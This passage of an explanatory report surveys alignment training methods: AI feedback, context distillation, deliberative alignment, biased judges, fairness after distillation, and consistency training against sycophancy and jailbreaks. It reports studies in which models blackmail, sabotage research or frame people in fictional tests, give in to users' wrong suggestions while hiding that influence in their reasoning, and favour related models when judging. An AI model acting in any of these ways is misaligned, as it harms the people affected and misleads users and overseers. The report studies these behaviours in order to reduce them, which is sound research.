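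The AI labeller was also sensitive to the order of the answers. When Lee and colleagues swapped two summaries, the large model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. They therefore asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities. If the model gives a summary a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.65.

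The smallest model's labels matched people's only 63% of the time, but a student of the same size trained on them still beat the baseline in 68% of comparisons. For helpful dialogue, a model scored its own answers from 1 to 10 and was trained with those scores as rewards. Raters preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. The model may have improved because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. For summaries, combining human and AI labels brought no further improvement.

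These models are old, and current ones are probably better judges, but predicting what a particular person wants is still difficult. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study concludes that this is too low to replace people.

### Training a model to behave as if it had a prompt

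Sometimes a model already behaves well if it has the right prompt, but a long prompt takes up space in its limited input and adds to the cost of every answer. Context distillation, the method from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* described earlier, avoids this by minimising

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\big\Vert\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the student. This differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself, which would mainly teach the student to write text that resembles the prompt.

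The student can memorize the prompt's effects because the prompt is the same for every input, unlike the pedestrian hidden from the driving student.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a 52B model as the teacher, with a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers recorded the teacher's probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position, then trained models of all sizes to match them. The smaller models therefore learned from a larger model as well as from the prompt.

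*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that its on-policy method worked better than training on the teacher's text for mathematics and text-based games. The researchers also used the method to train models to reproduce the effects of medical and safety prompts.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies a similar idea to written safety policies, with a different policy for each kind of request:

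1. A reasoning model that has been trained only to be helpful receives a request and the relevant policy, and reasons about the policy before answering.
2. A reward model that also has the policy filters out poor answers.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
4. Reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, improves the reasoning further.

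The student learns to recall the policy and apply it to new requests. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the principles only determine the labels, so the student must infer the rules from examples. OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But GPT-4o doesn't reason before answering, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policies.

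Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide more direct evidence on what the training answers should contain. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of model-written answers:

| Training answers | Misaligned behaviour afterwards |
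|---|---|
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 15% |
| The same, written with a prompt about ethics that was later removed | about 3% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit Claude's constitution | about 1% |
| The same advice without the rewriting | 19% |

The answers in the first two rows all avoided the harmful action, but those written with the prompt discussed the ethical reasons more. Some of the tests gave similar results when repeated with equal numbers of examples, so the explanations probably account for most of the difference. The advice is even more encouraging because it worked when the model itself faced the dilemma, although in training the user had faced it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised this advice itself, so the improvement didn't require a stronger teacher.

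In another test, Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs.

### What each method assumes

A developer can also fine-tune a model directly on the answers of a stronger, already aligned model. This requires no principles or new human labels, but the student may copy the teacher's faults, including traits that do not show in the teacher's answers.

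| Method | Main assumption | Where people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | People can write good answers | The answers, the labellers and their instructions |
| Human comparisons | People can recognise the better answer | The choices, the labellers and their instructions |
| AI feedback | The judge applies the principles as intended | The principles, and usually some labels to test the judge |
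| Context distillation | The model already behaves well with the prompt | The prompt |
| Deliberative alignment | The model reasons well about a policy it can see | The policies |
| An aligned model's answers | The teacher's behaviour is worth copying | The choice of teacher, and the earlier choices that shaped it |

Many developers combine these methods. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, one Claude model writes documents about a constitution and another writes questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answers the questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the student trains on those answers with the constitution removed from the prompt. A third Claude model then judges the student's own answers during reinforcement learning.

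### How laboratories divide the work now

Anthropic now uses models to write much of its alignment training data. Most of the alignment data for Claude 4, released in 2025, was still ordinary RLHF data from chats. Kutasov and colleagues say this worked for chatbots but not for agents that use tools. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses its constitution to write training conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers for training future models.

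Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model was trained partly on text from other models. It also says that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour.

OpenAI also uses both. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, along with specialised models from OpenAI and other companies, whose uses include safety. It also says that experienced professionals helped create examples of real office work. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning allows OpenAI's models to follow the company's safety policies.

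These documents don't give the proportion of human to AI labels, so it is unclear how much the models' behaviour still depends on human preferences. According to Lambert, developers first used AI feedback as a cheap substitute for human comparisons, but they now also use AI judges to evaluate finished models and to give rewards based on written criteria where no verifier exists.

Human labels can also train LLM judges. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), each training example includes a person's choice between two answers and a sentence or two explaining it. One person's judgement can then affect many more answers than that person could read.

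### Judges that favour related models

An AI judge may favour a student that learned from the judge's answers or from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found this bias with several judges. The bias was stronger for smaller students and certain types of question, and it was particularly hard to detect on subjective questions. This is a serious problem for alignment, which involves many such questions.

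Suppose two students are equally good, but one learned from model X and the other from model Y. If X prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, a developer who uses only X as a judge will conclude that X's student is better. If Y prefers its own student equally often, using both judges reveals that each favors its own student. The two judges could still share a bias, so the developer should also have people check some of the answers.

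The same bias could affect training as well as testing. If a judge gives higher rewards to outputs in its own style, a student trained on those rewards will probably move towards that style, whether or not users like it.

### Does a teacher fix its own values in place?

The practical case for AI feedback is strong. At Lee and colleagues' prices, 100,000 labels would cost $67,000 from people and $6,000 from a model. A single model can apply the same principles to every answer, whereas human labellers may interpret them differently. Bai and colleagues add that a developer can change the principles without collecting new human labels.

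The main objection to using a teacher model is that it may pass its own values to each new model without anyone outside the process checking them. A judge that consistently misreads a principle will teach the same mistake every time. The process can run with almost no outside input. For *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored the training data according to Claude's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) itself lists several Claude models among its authors.

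Kutasov and colleagues tried using their existing reward model as an automatic judge to select good training answers for the blackmail and sabotage tests. This worked even less well than the simple filter that left misaligned behaviour at 15%. They think the reward model, like Claude, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in these situations. They detected the failure because they tested the student's behaviour separately.

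One reply is that human labels also fix someone's values in place. InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, and nobody can read tens of thousands of rankings and work out what a model will learn from them. A written constitution is easier to examine. Anthropic publishes Claude's so that people can tell which behaviour it intended, and asked outside experts for comments while writing it. But publication doesn't show how a judge will interpret the text, or give the public a say in what it contains. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues for involving the public in writing such documents. It also notes how much Anthropic's constitution has changed since the 2022 version, which had fewer than 350 words. The 2026 version has about 34,000 tokens. It explains Anthropic's intentions more fully but also gives a judge more to interpret.

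A better approach is to keep some human labels as an independent check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes research on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, including proofs that this can recover human preferences under certain conditions. Lee and colleagues recommend that carefully trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could do serious harm. Expert labels work only where the experts can judge the answers, so they don't solve the problem of supervising a model that knows more than the experts do.

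## Does a teacher or labelled data do more to reduce bias?

Developers use "bias" for several problems, and the best remedy depends on which one they have. A model shows social bias when it treats some groups worse than others. It takes a shortcut when it relies on a misleading cue in the training data, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in positive reviews. A cue in the prompt, often the user's opinion, can also sway a language model's reasoning. These problems all differ from the statistical bias discussed earlier.

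A teacher can narrow the gaps between groups, but mainly when its own gaps are small. Correct labels address shortcuts more directly. A model can learn to resist cues in the prompt by training on its own answers to the same questions without the cue. This method needs no labels or separate teacher, but it also teaches the model to ignore users who are right.

### Gaps between groups after distillation

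Distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for small groups. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained models on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 percentage points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

To find the cause, they used photographs and treated each class as a group. On ImageNet, a student with the same design as its teacher gained 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on average but lost 2.6 on its ten worst classes. The worst classes also lost accuracy in the other five teacher–student pairs they tried.

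On CIFAR-100, by contrast, even the worst class gained from distillation. It stopped gaining when the researchers removed photographs so that the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. They then sorted the classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five sets, the teacher on average gave a wrong class more probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those sets. Rarity alone doesn't cause the damage, since the worst class gained 4.4 points in an equally imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

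Their remedy is to rely on the teacher only for the classes it has learned well. The usual mixed loss gives the teacher one weight for all examples. Lukasik and colleagues give it a separate weight for each class *y*:

$$\alpha_y = \max\left(0,\; \bar{p}_y - \frac{1-\bar{p}_y}{L-1}\right)$$

Here $\bar{p}_y$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the correct answer on held-out examples of class *y*, and *L* is the number of classes. The correct labels get the remaining weight, 1 − α. With two classes, a teacher that averages 0.9 on one class gets a weight of 0.8 there. If it averages 0.45 on the other, its weight there is zero and the student learns that class from the labels alone.

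The table shows the results in per cent. The CIFAR-100 figures are for the lopsided version.

| Training | CIFAR-100, all classes | CIFAR-100, worst ten | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNet, worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.2 | 2.3 | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary distillation | 45.4 | 0.9 | 76.4 | 22.0 |
| Separate weight for each class | 48.6 | 4.2 | 76.6 | 23.2 |

The separate weights improved on ordinary distillation throughout this table, but on ImageNet the labels alone were slightly better for the worst classes. One reason may be that when there are many classes, the formula can give considerable weight to a teacher that is confidently wrong. With 100 classes, a teacher that gives the right class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6 still gets a weight of 0.29. The experiments also covered only classes of photographs. To use the separate weights for groups of people,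 a developer would need to know which group each person belongs to.

### A teacher with smaller gaps

*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) reports more encouraging results for groups of people. Its main measure is the equalised odds difference. Suppose a model detects 95% of smiles on young faces and 90% on older ones, and wrongly reports a smile on 6% of unsmiling young faces and 8% of unsmiling older ones. The gaps are 5 and 2 points, so the equalised odds difference is 5, the larger of the two.

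They trained students to detect smiles in celebrity photographs and to detect hateful or offensive posts. The table gives the equalised odds difference in percentage points.

| Task and groups | Teacher | Student, labels only | Distilled, temperature 1 | Distilled, temperature 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Toxic posts, by race | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

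Higher temperatures narrowed the gaps, and the gender gap became smaller than the teacher's. This trend did not continue at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal for every answer and carry little information.

The teachers here had smaller gaps than the students trained on labels, which probably explains much of the difference from the census results. Distillation makes a student more like its teacher, whether the teacher's gaps are large or small. In a separate ImageNet test, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared pairs of models and counted how many of the 1,000 classes differed significantly in accuracy relative to the overall average. At temperature 10, the distilled student differed from a student trained on labels in 408 classes and from its teacher in only 86. About 50 classes would differ by chance at their threshold. However, copying the teacher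 doesn't explain how the gender gap fell below the teacher's, and the study doesn't establish the cause.

A developer should therefore measure the teacher's gaps between groups before distilling from it. But equalised odds can miss a bias in the labels. Suppose a company hired 60% of applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. A model that reproduces those decisions perfectly has an equalised odds difference of zero, because the measure treats the old decisions as correct. To correct the bias, the company would need new labels from people who judge whether each applicant was qualified.

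### Do distilled reasoning models stereotype more?

In June 2026, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models made in three ways with ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model read a stereotyped statement, such as "Rich people are smelly", and had to agree or disagree. Another language model judged the responses. With neutral instructions, the average rates of stereotyped answers were:

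| Training | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned baseline | 4.91% |
| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 4.46% |
| Distillation | 10.50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.40% |

The results for individual models don't support the conclusion that distillation doubles stereotyping, although these averages seem to show that it does. The next table compares each distilled student with an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

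| Student | Neutral instructions | Told to ignore content rules | Also told to hate a particular group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16% → 39% | 6% → 25% | 5% → 23% |
| Qwen 7B | 2% → 2% | 0% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| Llama 8B | 0% → 1% | 1% → 2% | 79% → 22% |
| Qwen 14B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 4% | 65% → 54% |

With neutral instructions, almost all of the rise came from the smallest model. When the prompt told models to ignore content rules, the rise was more consistent across models, but it was small in three of the four. When the prompt also told them to hate a particular group, two of the distilled models gave fewer stereotyped answers than their baselines.

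The average for reinforcement learning also comes almost entirely from one 1.5B model, at 43%. Its developers started from the distilled 1.5B model, which was already at 39%, so reinforcement learning added only about 4 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the smallest student learned its stereotypes from its teacher, DeepSeek's R1, which Kini and colleagues did not test. DeepSeek built these students from base and mathematics models, not from the instruction-tuned models that the study used as baselines. The 1.5B student may therefore have lacked some of the training that teaches a chatbot to reject such statements.

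The low rate for fine-tuning also doesn't show that human labels reduce stereotyping, because those models learned from written-out reasoning. A fair test would train one copy of a model on a teacher's answers and another on human answers to the same prompts.

### Removing a shortcut

Suppose 90% of the restaurant reviews in a training set that contain the word "ambience" are positive. A model can predict most of those labels from that word alone, but it will misclassify a review that criticizes the ambience. Collecting more reviews from the same source won't help, because the word will still predict the label. A teacher trained on these reviews is likely to learn the same shortcut and pass it on to the student.

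A small balanced set of labelled examples breaks the link. The developer could collect 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that mention the ambience, and the same numbers that don't, so that the mention doesn't predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022 that retraining only a network's last layer on such a set is often enough, since the network has usually learned more useful features as well. The developer has to know what the shortcut is, but only has to label its presence in the small set.

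Utama and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2020, which changes the teacher's answers. The developer first trains a deliberately biased model that relies on the shortcut, and records the probability β that it gives to the correct answer on each training example. If β is high, the example is easy to get right by using the shortcut, so the developer makes the teacher less confident about it. The target for answer *j* becomes

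$$t_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability. This is the same as giving each example its own temperature, 1/(1 − β). The table works through three reviews with invented probabilities.

| Review | β | Teacher's probability of "positive" | Temperature | Target for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, mentions the ambience | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.57 |
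| Positive, doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Negative, mentions the ambience | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.07 |

The first target is close to even, so treating the word as a sign of a good review does little to reduce the student's loss. The third stays confident, and training on it strongly pushes the student to learn what else makes a review negative.

This method needs a correct label for every training example, but the developer doesn't have to label the shortcut. A small model trained on few examples often learns shortcuts first, so it could serve as the biased model even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. The drawback is that the method would also make the student less certain about examples that are easy for good reasons, such as "The food was terrible", which is easy because its meaning is plain.

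Lowering the teacher's confidence also can't correct a wrong answer. If the teacher had relied on the shortcut in the third review and given "positive" 0.8, the target would still be 0.78. Yamamoto and Wainwright similarly note that temperature scaling, confidence filters and ensembles all leave the student imitating the teacher. A balanced labelled set can change the answer, so it is the better choice when the developer can identify the shortcut, but the softened teacher is more useful when nobody can identify it.

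A developer can also use a teacher to decide which examples people should label. *PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) selects images whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the images already labelled, because the teacher's guidance is weakest on those images.

Training a model to agree with itself has little effect on shortcuts it has learned. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods, including some on models that had learned a shortcut involving the word "ambiance", and found that the effect on the shortcut was close to zero. This makes sense, because a model that relies on a word every time already agrees with itself.

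### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A model might work out that the coat in the earlier example cost £100 before the discount, but answer £96 if the user adds, "I think it was £96." It may also write reasoning that justifies £96 without mentioning the user's suggestion.

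Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a remedy with three steps:

1. The model answers a question with no cue in the prompt, and writes out its reasoning.
2. The developer adds a cue to the same question, such as a user's guess.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give its original reasoning and answer to the new prompt.

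The teacher is the same model without the cue in its prompt. This is the reverse of context distillation, because the student learns to behave as if part of its prompt were missing.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples in which a user suggested a randomly chosen answer, and tested it on nine kinds of cue. For most cues, the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model gave a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. They trained the control model on its own answers to prompts without cues.

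| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside one answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer already in the model's reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Misleading outcomes of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
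| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The training reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and that of the eight untrained cues by an average of 37%. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers reduced the effect of the untrained cues by an average of 12%, which accounts for part of the 37%.

The method hardly reduced bias from the order of the answers, because every question lists its answers in some order and so has no version without the cue. It also did little to reduce bias from arguments for a wrong answer, perhaps because the model copies their faulty steps.

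On questions without cues, accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model had become somewhat worse at following the user when it should.

Consistency training has the advantage of needing no ground truth. Human labellers who can't check every step might approve coherent reasoning for a wrong answer, and so teach the model to produce more of it. On one set of difficult questions, 27% of the model's responses before training gave coherent reasoning for the wrong answer the cue pointed to. Consistency training reduced this to 15%.

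Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried training the model so that its internal activations, rather than its answers, matched those it has without the cue. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, gave worse overall results than training on each model's own answers. They did not test a stronger teacher, which might have worked better.

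The same method helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. In one test, training Gemini on its own refusals cut the success rate of these attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model had refused when asked plainly, because otherwise the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

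### What if the user is right?

If the model's own answer is wrong, consistency training teaches it to keep that answer. For example, if the model answers that a coat cost £96 and the user correctly suggests £100, the training target is still £96.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured how often this matters. The cue was correct on 239 of the 1,213 questions in their training data. Gemma, a 2B model, had given a different answer on 144 of those 239, and Llama, an 8B model, on 114.

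They trained both models with four kinds of consistency training, which matched the models' answers, activations, attention patterns, or rates of giving the suggested answer. They then looked at questions that each model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. Before training, the models followed more than half of the cues on these questions, whether the cues were correct or wrong. Afterwards they followed far fewer of both. The drop for correct cues ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

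Adding ground truth to the targets did not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues kept the model's own answer when it was right, corrected it when only the cue was right, and discarded the other examples. This training still reduced Gemma's tendency to follow correct cues slightly more than its tendency to follow wrong ones, and it protected the model less well against wrong cues.

This is a fair criticism of the method, but any method would struggle to do better when the model knows nothing about the question. "I think it's B" looks the same whether B is right or wrong, so the model can only learn how far to trust users in general. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the user suggests B. If users are right 80% of the time on such two-answer questions, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 0.73. If they are right only half the time, it stays at 0.4. In Gupta and colleagues'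 training data, the cue was right about one time in five, roughly what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions, so ignoring it was the correct lesson to learn.

To learn when to trust users, a model needs examples in which their suggestions are informative, and correct answers that show this. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study that did this with reinforcement learning. The suggestions were right half the time, the model was rewarded only for correct answers, and it continued to perform well when the suggestion was right.

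The protection was also narrower than in Chua and colleagues' tests. All the training cues came before the question, and when the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, the two methods that match activations or attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. Varying the cue's position during training extended the protection to cues at the end, but halved it for Llama when the cue came first. Training also reduced the models' response to five untrained kinds of cue less than their response to the trained kind, and training Llama on its own answers barely reduced its response to the untrained kinds.

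Consistency training can increase sycophancy in a model that is already strongly sycophantic. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. Every label was correct, but the models could match the labels just by agreeing with the user, and they went on to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training then reduced this sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased it. A labelled set in which the user is wrong half the time would remove this shortcut.

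### The labels each remedy needs

| Remedy | Correct answers | Labels for groups or cues | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil at a higher temperature | Optional | Group labels, to measure the gaps | A model with small gaps |
| Weight the teacher by group | For every training example and a held-out set | Group labels for the same examples | Any model, where it is reliable |
| Retrain on a balanced set | For a small set | Presence of the shortcut in that set | None |
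| Lower the teacher's confidence | For every training example | None, but requires a biased model | A model trained on the same data |
| Consistency training | None | A known cue that the developer can remove | The model itself, without the cue |
| Reward correct answers | For every question, or a verifier | A mixture of right and wrong cues | None |

Group labels are often the hardest to get. EU data-protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for consumer credit about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. People may also decline to answer, and guessing their group from a name or photograph adds errors that may be more common for some groups than others.

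Bias is also hard to measure in small groups. If a model is 90% accurate on 100 people from one group, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, as large as the loss for Asian men in the census test. A developer could ask volunteers to supply group labels for a test set and keep those labels out of training. That would be enough to compare a distilled student with one trained on ground-truth labels, but not to weight the teacher by group. The volunteers might also not be typical of the people the model will affect.
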